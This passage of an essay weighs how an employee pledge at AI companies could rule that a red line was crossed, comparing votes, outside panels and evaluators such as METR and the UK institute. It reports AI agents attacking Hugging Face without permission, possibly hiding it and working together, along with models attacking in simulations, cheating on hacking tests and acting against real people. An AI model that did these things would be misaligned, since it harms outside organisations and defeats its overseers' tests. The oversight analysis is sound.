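These large majorities are weak evidence that the answers were clear. Token holders avoid the penalty by voting with the majority, so they have a reason to predict how others will vote. *SoK* compares this to a beauty contest in which the judges win by picking the face that the other judges will pick. Signatories would face no fine, but they would also be tempted to vote based on what they expect others to do. Someone who thinks the trigger has fired but expects a weak walkout may vote no so that nobody has to attempt it.

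UMA's record is better than its scandals suggest. DL News credits it with resolving thousands of disputes without incident, and its chief executive, Hart Lambur, told the outlet he had seen no evidence of collusion between large holders and bettors. Critics still think ambiguous questions encourage such collusion, and *Prediction markets are unreliable truth machines* (Vigna, 2026) covers a lawsuit alleging that the process is open to manipulation. Vague wording still causes problems. In June 2026, a $345 million market on peace with Iran stalled because an interim agreement might not count as "permanent" (Dina, 2026, *Polymarket's $345 million Iran peace bet is stuck because nobody can agree*).

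The most useful lesson for a pledge may be to let signatories vote "not yet" as well as yes or no. *The Oracle Is Not Enough* (2026) examined 3,323 UMA votes, of which 823 ended in yes, 640 in no, and 1,792, or 54%, in "too early," meaning that someone had declared a result before the rules allowed it. Employees who see their company approaching a red line would probably make the same mistake. If the ballot offers only "fired" and "not fired," a signatory who thinks the line is close must either raise a false alarm or cast a vote that the company can present as clearing it. A "not yet" option would let signatories keep the pledge in force and vote again when they have more evidence.

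Unlike signatories, token holders can be anonymous, can buy extra votes and have no obligation to sacrifice anything after the vote. Their votes show that people scattered across the internet can reach a verdict within four days, but they are poor evidence of how people vote when voting yes could mean losing their jobs.

### What worker ballots show about speed and turnout

The 2026 union drive at Google DeepMind's London office is the closest example of such a vote at a frontier company. In May, 98% of the Communication Workers Union (CWU) members who voted backed a bid for recognition, which would give the union a right to negotiate for the staff. Nolan noted that DeepMind's other employees had held no vote, and the company's spokesperson likewise said there had been "no vote to unionize." A pledge vote in which only the keenest signatories took part would be open to the same objection.

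Management turned down the request in a letter of 19 May and offered talks through the state conciliation service, according to the CWU's *Google AI Workers to Enter Union Recognition Talks* (2026). Reuters' *Google rejects UK union recognition but offers talks via conciliation body* (2026) explains that this started a period of 20 working days, which the two sides could extend. On 1 December, almost seven months after the members' vote, Steinhorn reported that the ballot of all 1,200 employees had not yet taken place. The organizers hoped that more than half would take part. If exactly half do, 301 yes votes, about a quarter of the office, would win. That may be enough to choose a bargaining representative, but it would be weak support for a walkout.

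Some of the workers were considering "research strikes" if Google refused their demands, which include an independent ethics body and a right to refuse projects on moral grounds. Lovely's *AI Worker Power is Near Its Peak* quotes the plan from the Guardian: staff would avoid work likely to improve core products such as Gemini, Google's AI model, but keep making minor updates so that nobody noticed. Secrecy protects individual strikers, but it suits a pledge badly. If management can't tell who has stopped working, neither can the other strikers, so they can't be reassured by seeing colleagues act. A few people could also vote for the strike and then work as usual without anyone knowing.

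Official ballots can take even longer. The Central Arbitration Committee's *Recognition Decision* (2026) describes one at an Apple store in Cambridge, where the CWU applied for recognition on 15 May 2025. The two sides disagreed about which workers to include and about the union's access to them, and ballot papers did not go out until 5 March 2026. Voting closed 13 days later. All 88 eligible workers voted, 17 for the union and 71 against, but the committee withheld the result until 19 May while it considered a complaint about the employer's conduct.

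The vote took under two weeks, but the arguments around it took most of a year. A pledge needs no permission from the employer or the state, so an organizer who had already settled the voter roll and the rules could avoid nearly all of those arguments. The turnout is encouraging, though 88 people in one shop are easier to reach than several hundred researchers who may not know who else has signed. The result is also a warning to organizers, because a union that had pressed its case for ten months lost by four to one once everybody voted in secret.

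### Honest fear and objective evidence

American miners once did something close to what pledge signatories would do, and their case reached the US Supreme Court as *Gateway Coal Co. v. Mine Workers* (1974). On 15 April 1971, a worker at a Pennsylvania coal mine noticed that the air was moving unusually slowly. A ventilation structure had collapsed, cutting the airflow from the normal 28,000 cubic feet a minute to 11,000. Such a drop can let explosive gas build up. Two days later, inspectors found that three foremen had entered normal readings in their records.

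The day after that, about 200 miners met and voted not to work unless the company suspended all three. The company gave in. The verdict came three days after the accident, far faster than in any of the British ballots, because the miners had a union, a meeting place and an inspector's findings. When the company brought two of the foremen back in June, miners on all three shifts went on strike, and the union refused to let an arbitrator decide.

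The court of appeals sided with the miners. It reasoned that an arbitrator "is not staking his life on his impartial decision," so no one else should have to stake theirs on it. This is one of the best arguments for letting the people at risk decide.

The Supreme Court reversed the decision by eight votes to one. The miners' contract sent disputes to arbitration, and the Court read this as an implied promise not to strike over them. Section 502 of the Labor Management Relations Act makes an exception for employees who stop work in good faith because of "abnormally dangerous conditions." The justices agreed that a stoppage solely to escape immediate danger was lawful, but they held that a union relying on the exception needs "ascertainable, objective evidence" that the danger exists, not just an honest belief.

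They reasoned that a test of sincerity alone would leave courts guessing at workers' motives. Under such a test, anyone who honestly feared that a colleague might someday make a mistake could walk out, whatever the contract said. The miners' complaint was partly of this kind, since the ventilation was working again and they were objecting to the men in charge of checking it. Justice Douglas, dissenting, thought the majority made light of foremen who had falsified safety records in an especially hazardous mine.

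The Court also doubted that a vote of union members could replace a finding by the union's own safety committee. The contract let the committee order miners out of a dangerous area, but committee members could be removed for acting arbitrarily. A vote by 200 union members avoided this penalty, the only one for a reckless decision. A vote of the signatories would also avoid it, since voters can't be removed for voting carelessly.

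The rule would apply to few AI employees, because it limits an exception to a no-strike promise, and most staff at American AI companies have no union contract containing such a promise. They may have other protection. In *NLRB v. Washington Aluminum* (1962), the Court protected seven non-union workers who had walked out of a bitterly cold machine shop, and held that it did not matter whether leaving was reasonable. But that case was about the workers' own conditions, and section 502 covers danger at "the place of employment." An engineer who fears that a model will help a stranger build a weapon is worried about the public. A lawyer could argue that a sufficiently dangerous model also threatens the people in the building, but several hundred employees would be risking their jobs on a bold argument. American labor law does not govern the London office.

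Organizers should probably adopt the standard anyway. Signatories who vote after a dated document or a failed test can show that evidence to a court, a journalist or a doubtful colleague, rather than having to defend the sincerity of their alarm.

### Feeling bound, and being seen to disagree

The strongest reason to let signatories vote is that people who take part in a decision may feel more obliged to carry it out. A researcher who has read the file, argued with friends and voted has helped make the decision, and even if she lost, she accepted the procedure. The Gateway mine strike offers some support for this. About 200 of the mine's roughly 550 production and maintenance workers came to the April meeting, but the June strike spread across every shift. However, those miners had a union and went underground together, so they probably had stronger reasons for solidarity than signatories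 scattered across research teams.

A secret ballot weakens this sense of obligation. Nobody can remind a colleague that she voted yes, and someone can vote yes to feel principled and then keep working. An open ballot would fix that, but it would expose every voter, and few people on a visa would accept that. Organizers could ask a second question on the same secret ballot, "Will you stop work on Monday if yes wins?" The answers would still be only promises, but they would be more recent than the original signatures.

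A vote is also harder to keep secret when more people take part. If each of 200 voters has a 1% chance of telling an outsider about the vote, and they act independently, the chance that at least one does is 87%. For a group of five, it is about 5%. A leak would give the company several days to offer concessions, restrict access to documents or look for the people who called the vote. A leak of the evidence file would be more serious, because the file may contain details that make a dangerous model easier to misuse, and the people who wrote it could face legal action.

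A vote of 180 to 20 would do more than any expert finding to convince signatories that their colleagues will leave. A vote of 110 to 90 is a valid majority, but it would show everyone that 45% of the signatories reject the verdict, and the company could put that figure in a press release within the hour. In the earlier example, the walkout of 200 collapsed when 22% rejected the verdict.

Raising the threshold for a yes verdict to 80% would ensure that any such verdict had enough support to hold. But 101 voters who each recognize a fired trigger 60% of the time would almost never reach that threshold, so only the plainest violations would activate the pledge. Keeping the threshold at half and announcing only that yes had won would hide how narrow a close win was, but cautious signatories would then have to guess the margin even after a wide one.

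## A named panel of outsiders

The panelists could be retired judges, academics or former safety researchers, serving as individuals rather than as staff of the organizations that test AI models. Unlike signatories voting on the question, they would have no shares or visas at stake, and five people can read a whole file of evidence and keep it secret more easily than several hundred can. But signatories would be giving up their work on the word of people who risk much less, and the company has no duty to show the panel anything.

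### Five people instead of two hundred

By Condorcet's formula, a panel whose members are each right 80% of the time reaches the correct majority verdict about 90% of the time with three members, 94% with five and 97% with seven. The seven-member panel is nearly as accurate as the earlier group of 101 less accurate voters, which reached 98%. Five specialists who have read the same papers and worked in the same laboratories would do worse because they share blind spots, so choosing people from different fields would help.

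Even a panel this good would often disagree. All five members would give the same answer about 33% of the time, and about 26% of verdicts would be three to two. An organizer should explain this while collecting signatures, so that nobody later takes a single dissent as a sign that something has gone wrong. Requiring four votes out of five for a yes would cut false alarms from about 6% to under 1%, but raise missed triggers from 6% to 26%.

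The company would need to win over only three people, and it could try to do so legally, with a research grant or the prospect of a job. It therefore matters who picks the panel. If the organizer does it alone, the company will say the panelists are the organizer's friends, and it may be right. If the company has a veto, it can reject everyone who might rule against it. One compromise is for the organizer to nominate people and for signatories to approve them by secret ballot before the pledge takes effect. The company could object to a nominee publicly but not block one. The pledge would then name the panelists, so each employee would know whose judgment she was accepting when she signed.

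The panel also needs money that does not depend on its verdict. If 200 signatories each paid $500, the organizer could pay each of five panelists $20,000 in advance, whether or not a case ever arose. Some of the money might have to go toward insurance, since the company could sue panelists who publicly accused it of crossing a red line. A wealthy donor could cover the whole cost, but critics would question the donor's motives.

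### The AGI panel at OpenAI

The AI industry has already tried, at least on paper, giving a question like this to outside experts. In 2019, Microsoft invested $1 billion in OpenAI for access to its technology. The deal excluded artificial general intelligence, or AGI, which the contract defined as "a highly autonomous system that outperforms humans at most economically valuable work." That wording became public years later in a court case between Elon Musk and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, according to *Microsoft and OpenAI’s definition of AGI was just revealed*.

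At first, OpenAI decided for itself whether it had reached AGI. CryptoSlate's *AGI is excluded from IP licenses with Microsoft* quotes the company's website: "The board determines when we've attained AGI." Microsoft had access through 2030, and only a declaration of AGI by the board put that access at risk, according to Holmes, Palazzolo and Efrati's *OpenAI and Microsoft Duel Over AGI in High-Stakes Negotiation*. Futurism relayed a Wall Street Journal report that some Microsoft executives had always thought the AGI clause "arbitrary and unenforceable." OpenAI executives had reportedly discussed declaring AGI after releasing a coding agent better than an advanced human programmer.

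The companies had tried to make the test more concrete. Under a 2023 agreement, OpenAI would reach AGI only when its systems could generate the maximum profits owed to its earliest investors, about $100 billion. Willison (2026) traces this and the later versions in *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*. Even with a dollar figure, somebody would still have had to judge whether a system could earn that much before it had done so.

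Under a change the companies made on 28 October 2025, OpenAI would still make the declaration, but an independent expert panel would have to verify it (OpenAI, 2025). Verification would end OpenAI's revenue-sharing payments to Microsoft and Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods. The payments came to about 20% of OpenAI's revenue, according to Reuters' *OpenAI’s AGI chase is a tricky mix of concept and contract*. OpenAI therefore had a strong financial reason to want the panel to verify the declaration, and Microsoft had one to want it rejected.

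The companies did not explain who would sit on the panel or what criteria it would use, as The Decoder's *OpenAI and Microsoft call AGI pointless* pointed out shortly afterwards. In February 2026 OpenAI said that the definition of AGI and the process for confirming it had not changed. On 27 April, OpenAI (2026) announced that its payments would continue through 2030, up to a fixed total and "independent of OpenAI's technology progress," but did not mention the panel. Willison and Hayden Field, in *Microsoft and OpenAI’s famed AGI agreement is dead*, both took the new wording to mean that the AGI clause was dead.

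The arrangement lasted six months. No public record shows that the companies named a panelist or that the panel met, so the episode is poor evidence of how well such a panel would judge. Still, two companies with billions of dollars at stake ended up preferring a date and a cap to a panel's verdict. They may have had other reasons, since the April deal also let OpenAI sell its products through any cloud provider.

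The October agreement's panel could only check a declaration that OpenAI had already made, so it would have had nothing to do if OpenAI had kept quiet. A pledge that let only one person or group refer cases to its panel would have the same weakness, so the panelists should be able to open a case themselves or at the request of a fairly small number of signatories. Under the October agreement, Microsoft's research rights would also expire after 2030 even if the panel never reached a verdict. A pledge likewise needs to specify what happens if its panel never rules.

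OpenAI and Microsoft could abolish their trigger because both were parties to the contract. An AI company can't abolish the trigger in an employee pledge, which it never signed, but it can rewrite its own safety framework. This is the published policy that sets out which capabilities the company considers dangerous and how it will respond. If the pledge refers to "the company's safety framework," the company could loosen a limit the day before exceeding it. Attaching a dated copy of the framework to the pledge would prevent this.

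Reuters compares the AGI clause to catastrophe bonds, which make investors cover part of an insurer's losses after a disaster. Vague terms led to a five-year legal fight over a 2008 hurricane, and issuers have since moved toward triggers that are easier to observe, such as the wind speed at a particular place. Companies that buy experimental drugs often tie part of the price to whether the US Food and Drug Administration approves the drug by a certain date. The market for insurance against corporate defaults instead kept a committee to decide. Few red lines in AI are as easy to measure as wind speed, but a panel will disagree less often if the pledge leaves it less to interpret.

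### A rulebook written for Google

In early 2026, Alex Turner, then a research scientist at Google DeepMind, proposed a comparable body and worked out its rules. His seven-person Review Body would check government contracts against two red lines: Google's AI could not select and attack targets without appropriate human control, and it could not profile people in bulk without a specific reason to investigate them. At the time, the Pentagon was pressing AI companies to accept military contracts with few restrictions. Google proposed language to keep its Gemini model out of domestic mass surveillance and out of autonomous weapons without humans "in the loop," but the Pentagon much preferred "all lawful uses," according to a Washington Post report relayed by Fortune (2026).

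Most of the members would be insiders. At least four would come from Google's AI research teams and two from its public-sector business. The seventh would come from outside AI research, such as a lawyer or an ethicist. Their findings would be advisory, and Google's leaders could overrule them. The details are still useful for a pledge, because Turner wrote them assuming that people in the company would look for loopholes.

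| Working part | Turner's Review Body | Possible rule for a pledge panel |
|---|---|---|
| Appointment | Google's Chief Scientist chooses all members | Organizer nominates, signatories approve |
| Size | Seven | Five, plus two alternates |
| Term | Two years, staggered | Two years, staggered, but members finish any open case |
| Pay | Normal salary, with at least a fifth of working time set aside | Fixed fee, paid in advance |
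| Recusal | Public-sector members skip their own teams' deals | Members skip cases about any company in which they have a financial or family interest |
| Quorum | Four | Five, counting alternates |
| Deadline | Ten business days, plus up to ten more | Seven days, plus up to seven more |
| Vacancy | Chief Scientist appoints a replacement within 30 days | First alternate takes over at once |

Several of Turner's rules would work differently in a pledge. The Review Body's ten days would begin only once it had complete documents. That is reasonable at Google, where a sensitive contract could not go ahead during the review, so the sales team would want to hand over the paperwork quickly. Under a pledge, the disputed work continues while the panel deliberates, so the company would gain by handing over documents late. The panel's deadline should therefore run from when it receives the complaint.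 Turner's maximum of 20 business days is also long enough for a company to finish testing a model and release it.

Vacancies have the same problem. If the Review Body fell below four members, Google could not sign new contracts of the most sensitive kind until it had filled the seats. But an empty seat on a pledge panel would not hurt the company and might leave the panel tied two to two, so it is worth naming alternates in advance.

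Turner relied on publicity to give the findings some force. If Google's leaders went ahead with a contract that the Review Body considered non-compliant, they would have to explain the decision to it in writing. All the company's AI staff would learn from a yearly report how often this had happened. A member who resigned in protest could describe the disagreement to the same staff in general terms, without asking permission. A pledge panel should copy this rule on resignations, since signatories would otherwise have to guess why someone had left in the middle of a case.

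One provision comes close to a conditional pledge. An employee could ask whether the project she worked on complied with the red lines and would get an answer within ten business days. If the adjudicator had found that it did not comply and leaders had overruled that finding, Google could not require her to keep working on it. But she would stop alone and move to other work at Google, which would put much less pressure on the company than a walkout.

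Google apparently never adopted the proposal. By Turner's account, he sent it on 1 April to Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, who referred him to two senior policy staff. Their subordinates liked it but told him a decision would take months. News of Google's classified deal with the Pentagon broke before the end of April, and Turner left the company over the deal. Hassabis has separately expressed doubt that any governance board would do the right thing in a crisis. Turner answers that an executive would face the same pressure with more money at stake and less scrutiny.

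### Committees that can stop a drug trial

Medicine has much better evidence that a small panel can examine confidential data and apply a rule that was set in advance. In many large drug trials, neither the patients nor their doctors know who is taking the drug, and the company running the trial is not supposed to look at the results before the end. A data monitoring committee, usually a few doctors and statisticians, sees the results as they accumulate and recommends whether to continue the trial.

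In the Women's Health Initiative, an American trial of hormone therapy, 16,608 women took either hormones or a placebo. The researchers planned to follow them for about eight and a half years. On 31 May 2002, after an average follow-up of just over five years, the monitoring board recommended stopping. Breast cancer cases had crossed a boundary the researchers had set beforehand, and the overall risks appeared to exceed the benefits. The researchers stopped that part of the trial and published the results in July.

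These boundaries have to allow for repeated checks. If statisticians test a useless drug five times as data accumulate, each time accepting a 5% risk of a false positive, the drug has about a 14% chance of appearing to work at least once. Many trials therefore require very strong evidence at the early checks and relax the standard toward the end.

A pledge panel would face the same problem each time the company produced a new model. Suppose it examined 12 models in a year, none of them over the red line, with an independent 5% chance of a false alarm on each. It would have a 46% chance of raising at least one false alarm. To keep the risk for the whole year at 5%, it would have to cut the risk on each model to about 0.4%, and would then miss more real violations.

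Monitoring committees sometimes clash openly with the companies they oversee. On 22 March 2021, AstraZeneca announced that its Covid-19 vaccine had been 79% effective at preventing symptomatic illness in an American trial. That evening, the trial's monitoring board wrote to the company and to US health officials, objecting that the announcement relied on outdated data. The National Institute of Allergy and Infectious Diseases made the complaint public within hours. In the letter, which soon reached the press, the board put the likely figure between 69% and 74%. On 25 March, AstraZeneca published an updated figure of 76%.

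The updated figure was lower than the company's but higher than the board's range. The board won a correction because it had seen the data itself and could complain to a government agency as well as to the company. A pledge panel might have no such agency to turn to, so it would probably need to be free to publish on its own.

The comparison with a trial's monitoring board is strongest when the trigger is a test score, because a panel could check whether a model had passed a threshold much as a board checks whether results have crossed a boundary. It is weak when the trigger is something like a company abandoning its safety commitments, for which nobody can calculate a boundary. The trial's rules also give the board access to the data, whereas AI companies have not promised a pledge panel such access.

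Inside AI companies, the people with that kind of access are usually less independent. OpenAI has a four-member safety committee led by Zico Kolter, a computer science professor. According to Fortune (2025), Kolter told reporters that the committee could request delays to model releases until the company had put certain protections in place. Observers saw Altman's departure from the committee in 2024 as a move toward independence, but all four members sit on one of OpenAI's boards. Signatories would find it hard to treat them as outsiders, though a pledge panel would probably see much less than they do.

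### Experts with ties to the industry

The United Nations has had trouble finding AI experts whom everyone accepts as independent. Secretary-General António Guterres called its new scientific panel on AI the "first global, fully independent scientific body" of its kind, CTV News reported. Guterres proposed the members, who serve three-year terms, and the General Assembly made the final decision. The UN's *Panel Members* page lists the head of a Microsoft laboratory in Kenya and a research leader at Google DeepMind alongside academics and the journalist Maria Ressa.

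Those two affiliations were public from the start, but an investigation in September 2026 found less obvious ones. Ahmed (2026) reports in *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest After Byline Times Exposes AI Panel’s Ties* that the panel had close ties to donors who had financed OpenAI and Anthropic, which it had assessed, and that the UN responded by acknowledging conflicts of interest.

A conflict of interest is a reason to distrust a finding, but it doesn't prove that anyone distorted it. The UN panel also assesses AI in general rather than ruling on whether one company has broken a promise. But suspicion alone could be enough to undermine a pledge, since a walkout can collapse when a few more signatories doubt the verdict. A company that discovered an undisclosed grant to one panelist might be able to stop the walkout by revealing it, without disputing the evidence.

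Excluding everyone with a connection would leave very few experts. Suppose 60% of the people qualified to interpret dangerous-capability tests have worked for an AI company, own shares in one, or have taken money from its funders. If an organizer chose five of them at random, the chance that none had a tie would be about 1%. A more practical rule would exclude anyone with a current or recent financial tie to the accused company or a direct rival, and require panelists to disclose all other ties publicly. Those should include ties to campaign groups, because a panelist who has spent years demanding that a company shut down is as easy to attack as one who used to work there.

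Ties can also form after the verdict. A panelist who clears the company in March might join it in June, and signatories would wonder when talks about the job began. *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which OpenAI published in November 2026, includes protocols for a group of outside assessors that cover conflict disclosures and cool-off periods. A pledge could ask panelists to promise that, for two years after a verdict, they will not take money from the company they judged. Some good candidates would refuse, since two years is a long time to stay away from the best-paying employers in the field.

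Another option is to give most of the seats to people who have never depended on the AI industry, such as a retired judge, a medical statistician and an air-accident investigator. They could question non-voting technical advisers who had declared their interests. This panel would be slower, and its members might miss a subtle flaw in a test. But many disputes about a red line are partly about what the words of the pledge mean, and a judge would probably handle that better than a machine-learning researcher.

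### What employees can tell the panel

Even an independent panel can rule only on what it knows, and confidentiality agreements limit what employees can tell it. Services such as Third Opinion partly address this by letting employees of AI companies anonymously ask independent experts questions worded to reveal nothing confidential. An employee might ask whether it would be dangerous to release a model that had failed a certain kind of test, without mentioning that her employer was about to do so.

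A pledge panel could answer questions of that kind, and its answers would help signatories agree on what the trigger means. But the experts could say that skipping a test would cross the red line without knowing whether the company had skipped it. They also couldn't tell whether the employee knew all the relevant facts, or whether three worried messages came from three people. Confirming where she works would help, but it would also make her easier to identify.

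American law limits what else she can tell the panel. Under the Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016, a person may disclose a trade secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer, solely to report or investigate a suspected violation of the law. This exception doesn't cover disclosure to a panel of professors, and it may not apply when a company breaks its own safety framework, since doing so isn't necessarily illegal. Whistleblower statutes mostly protect reports to regulators or managers, not to private groups. She can generally point the panel to material the company has already published, and she may be able to discuss her own working conditions if she isn't a supervisor. She should consult her own lawyer before telling the panel anything else.

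Legal protection may also come too late to save her job. *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves* (Koch, 2026) cites OpenAI's latest firings as evidence that self-regulation by AI companies is risky. Koch helps AI whistleblowers and so isn't neutral, but an employee deciding whether to contact a panel would surely notice the firings too. The panel can reduce the danger a little by never asking who has signed the pledge.

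The safest source of confidential evidence is the company itself. Under Turner's rules for classified contracts, two or three members of the Review Body would have security clearance, read the secret material and give the others a summary without the secrets. If the others doubted the summary, they could vote to send another cleared person to check. An AI company could similarly let two panelists read a test report under a confidentiality agreement, as long as the agreement left them free to announce their conclusion.

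The company will often refuse to answer the panel's questions, and the panel then has to decide what the refusal means. Suppose a company that had crossed the line would refuse 80% of the time, and one that had not would refuse 30% of the time, to protect its trade secrets. If the panel initially thought the two possibilities equally likely, a refusal should raise its estimate that the trigger has fired to about 73%. That is enough for some signatories, but not for the colleague on a visa, who wants to be 80% sure. The company can also make a refusal uninformative by announcing, before any dispute, that it never answers questions from pledge panels. It would then be just as likely to refuse whether or not it had crossed the line, so the panel's estimate would stay at 50%.

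## External evaluators and government safety institutes

A panel of outsiders, such as professors, has to ask the company for evidence, and the company can refuse. Some organizations already have inside access. Government safety institutes in Britain and the United States test models before companies release them, and in August 2026 METR, a private group that evaluates AI systems, published a report based on internal records of a serious incident at OpenAI. A body like this could judge whether a pledge's trigger has fired using far better evidence than a panel of professors would probably see. But it depends on companies for that access, and they would have less reason to grant it if its findings could lead much of their staff to walk out.

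### With the evaluator's consent or without it

If an evaluator agrees, an organizer can name it in the pledge as the body that decides whether the trigger has fired. The evaluator can then ask for clearer wording before anyone signs, and it must give the signatories an answer by a deadline.

Alternatively, the organizer can tie the trigger to results that an evaluator publishes for its own reasons. For example, a pledge might take effect if the UK's institute reports that the company's newest model can complete a particular simulated cyberattack without help. The organizer needs nobody's consent to do this, just as an insurer can tie a catastrophe bond to a wind reading without asking the weather station's operator.

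Consent will be hard to get, because an evaluator that agreed to call walkouts would probably receive fewer invitations to test models. Relying on published findings avoids that problem, but it yields a verdict only if the evaluator tests the right model for the right danger, publishes the result while it still matters, and words it so that signatories can tell whether it meets the condition. Suppose the trigger has fired, the evaluator has an 80% chance of testing the model, and each later step (the right danger, prompt publication, usable wording) has a 50% chance if the earlier ones have happened. The pledge then produces a verdict only 10% of the time. Signatories miss the trigger the other 90% of the time, even though the evaluator has done nothing wrong.

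Relying on an evaluator's report without its consent also doesn't keep the evaluator out of the dispute. Once its staff learn that one sentence in their next report could lead several hundred employees to stop work, they will think harder about that sentence, and so will the company if it reviews the draft.

### METR's six days at OpenAI

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI asked METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety group, to analyze the attack, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). METR's resulting report, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), describes the terms of the investigation in unusual detail.

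Two METR employees and a Redwood researcher on contract to METR spent six days at OpenAI's offices. They had planned a single two-day visit at the end of July, but OpenAI invited them back twice in August to fill gaps in the data. In the end they had about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' work and more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had exchanged. They also spoke at some length with nine OpenAI researchers. They could ask for more data but could not search OpenAI's systems themselves. They also could not run the unreleased model behind about 95% of the agents. OpenAI said its own researchers could no longer use that model either.

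METR took no fee, in line with its usual policy, but accepted free use of OpenAI's models, which it valued at roughly $400,000, because three people could not read all the material in six days. GPT-5.6 Sol did most of the reading, and about 5% of the agents under investigation ran on that same model. METR warned that this AI help was often unreliable and may have described the agents' conduct too charitably.

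OpenAI set the dates under investigation, 26 June to 13 July, and agreed on seven questions with the investigators. These covered which models took part, what instructions they had, what they did and why, whether they hid it, whether they worked together, and, at OpenAI's request, whether the test itself had encouraged them. The investigators agreed not to assess OpenAI's safeguards, its planned fixes, or whether the attack belonged to a wider pattern. None of the questions was about whether the incident had crossed a threshold in OpenAI's safety framework, such as the disputed "Critical" level, and METR did not rule on that.

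Whether such a report could establish that a pledge's trigger has fired therefore depends on the trigger's wording. METR found that about 700 agents took part in the attack, which would settle a trigger such as "the company's AI agents attack another organization without permission" but not "the company's safeguards prove inadequate," because METR had agreed not to examine whether the safeguards were adequate.

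OpenAI could also remove anything from the report that was not already public. It limited direct quotations from the agents' reasoning to 30, whereas METR's private version had more than 100. It also commented on emphasis and tone, and METR made some changes in response. In return, METR could describe the terms of the work and open the report with a statement about the cuts. METR wrote that, except where the text noted otherwise, OpenAI had removed nothing important to the conclusions. A pledge could require a similar statement from any adjudicator that reads company secrets, since signatories mainly need to know whether the hidden material would change the adjudicator's conclusion.

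### How much a friendly invitation costs

METR acknowledged in a footnote that its work relies on strong relationships with AI companies. The investigators knew their report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders after the next incident. They wrote that this had "impacted judgment calls" during drafting and redaction, but they stood by their substantive conclusions.

One commenter on the LessWrong version, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning*, argued that no other industry would call such a report independent. The commenter praised the investigators but wanted them to have the kind of access and editorial freedom that the National Transportation Safety Board has when it investigates American air crashes. Another commenter pointed out that OpenAI had twice let the team return for more data.

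Hosting METR did not let OpenAI stop it from publishing embarrassing findings. The terms of access matter more when an evaluator finds nothing. Suppose signatories think there is a 50% chance that the company has crossed the line, and the evaluator never accuses an innocent company. If the evaluator can look anywhere and would catch a real violation 80% of the time, a report of no violation should lower the signatories' estimate to about 17%. If the company restricts the evaluator so that it would catch a violation only 30% of the time, the same report should lower the estimate only to about 41%. A finding against the company would be equally convincing in both cases. Signatories can therefore rely more on an invited evaluator's report of a violation than on its report that it found none.

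METR published its report on 26 August, four weeks after agreeing to the terms and just over six weeks after the last day it examined. It had drafted a report after its first visit, using about 285 transcripts that OpenAI had selected, and revised it heavily once it had more. An adjudicator with a seven-day deadline would have had to base its ruling on something like that first draft.

On 28 July, the day before it agreed to OpenAI's terms, METR urged companies to log incidents of this kind and to let independent researchers investigate the most serious ones, or at least review the company's investigation, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. If companies committed to this in advance, an evaluator would have less to lose by publishing a harsh report, because its next investigation would not depend on the company inviting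 it again.

### What Britain's institute tests and publishes

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) is the national body for testing advanced models. It tests them in fields such as hacking, chemistry and biology, according to the UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*. Companies take part by agreement, and AISI describes its work with Anthropic and OpenAI as voluntary. It signed a research memorandum with Google DeepMind in December 2025 and announced a partnership with Microsoft in May 2026.

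People disagree about how much the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) covers. The government renamed it from the AI Safety Institute in 2025, and in a review of that year AISI called its new remit clearer and more focused. Raconteur's *What the UK's AI Security Institute means for buyers, not builders* describes the remit as narrow and shrinking, while the OECD's *AI Security Institute (formerly AI Safety Institute, AISI)* (2026) calls it broader than before. Either way, AISI mostly studies models, so it may never publish anything relevant to a pledge whose red line is about conduct, such as a company quietly dropping a promise to its safety team.

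AISI publishes many findings about models and often names the models. In September 2026, it reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra carried out unauthorized attacks in simulations more often than the company's earlier models had. An organizer could write a trigger around a finding this clear, provided the pledge specified that simulations count. Otherwise signatories could disagree about whether a contrived test counts, as in the earlier deception example.

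However, AISI said in a November 2024 review of its first year that its results often contained sensitive material and that it could not release them all. This complicates a pledge that relies on AISI's results, because a test showing that a model can help someone build a weapon is the kind of result a government would keep secret.

AISI also does not appear to certify models as safe. The publications it lists up to October 2026 include measurements of what models can do, tests of their safeguards and a lot of research, but no pass or fail verdicts. In its summary of AISI's first trends report, the government praised companies' progress on safeguards but acknowledged that testers could get around every system's protections in some way. A pledge triggered by any such bypass would have fired immediately, while one that required AISI to declare a model unsafe might never fire.

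A test score would be more precise, but scores depend on how the tester runs the test. In research published in summer 2026, AISI found that letting AI agents use more computing power changed how capable they appeared. It also found models cheating in all its tests of hacking ability. A trigger based on a score would therefore have to specify the version of the test, how much computing power the model can use and what happens if it cheats. Even then, a company whose staff were about to walk out would probably object that the British and American institutes use different tests. OpenAI and Anthropic have both made that complaint, according to Raconteur's *Inside the UK's AI Security Institute*.

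During one of AISI's own routine hacking tests, AI agents took unauthorized action against real people and organizations. AISI disclosed the incident and later published an analysis of why the model, Mythos 5, had behaved that way. If a pledge's trigger had been an attack on a real organization by the company's model, AISI would have been judging an event that happened under its own supervision. That would have given it an interest in blaming the model, while the company could have blamed the test.

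### The American center and the White House

The US government tests AI models through the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in May 2026, adding to earlier ones with other developers. The agreements let CAISI test models before and after release and allow testing in classified settings. CAISI had already completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased advanced models. Developers often gave it versions with weakened safeguards or none, so that testers could see the models' underlying capabilities.

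A pledge panel is unlikely to get that kind of access. But the announcement describes measurement, research and "voluntary product improvements," and mentions no power to approve a model or block its release.

The announcement also shows that the center takes instructions from the administration. CAISI had renegotiated its earlier agreements to reflect directives from the commerce secretary and the administration's AI plan. By November 2026 it had been renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI. According to PBS News' *AP sources* (2026), its officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office, which raised concerns about its independence. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) reported that it had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research. A pledge tied in May to the center's publications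 would have had no new ones to rely on by November.

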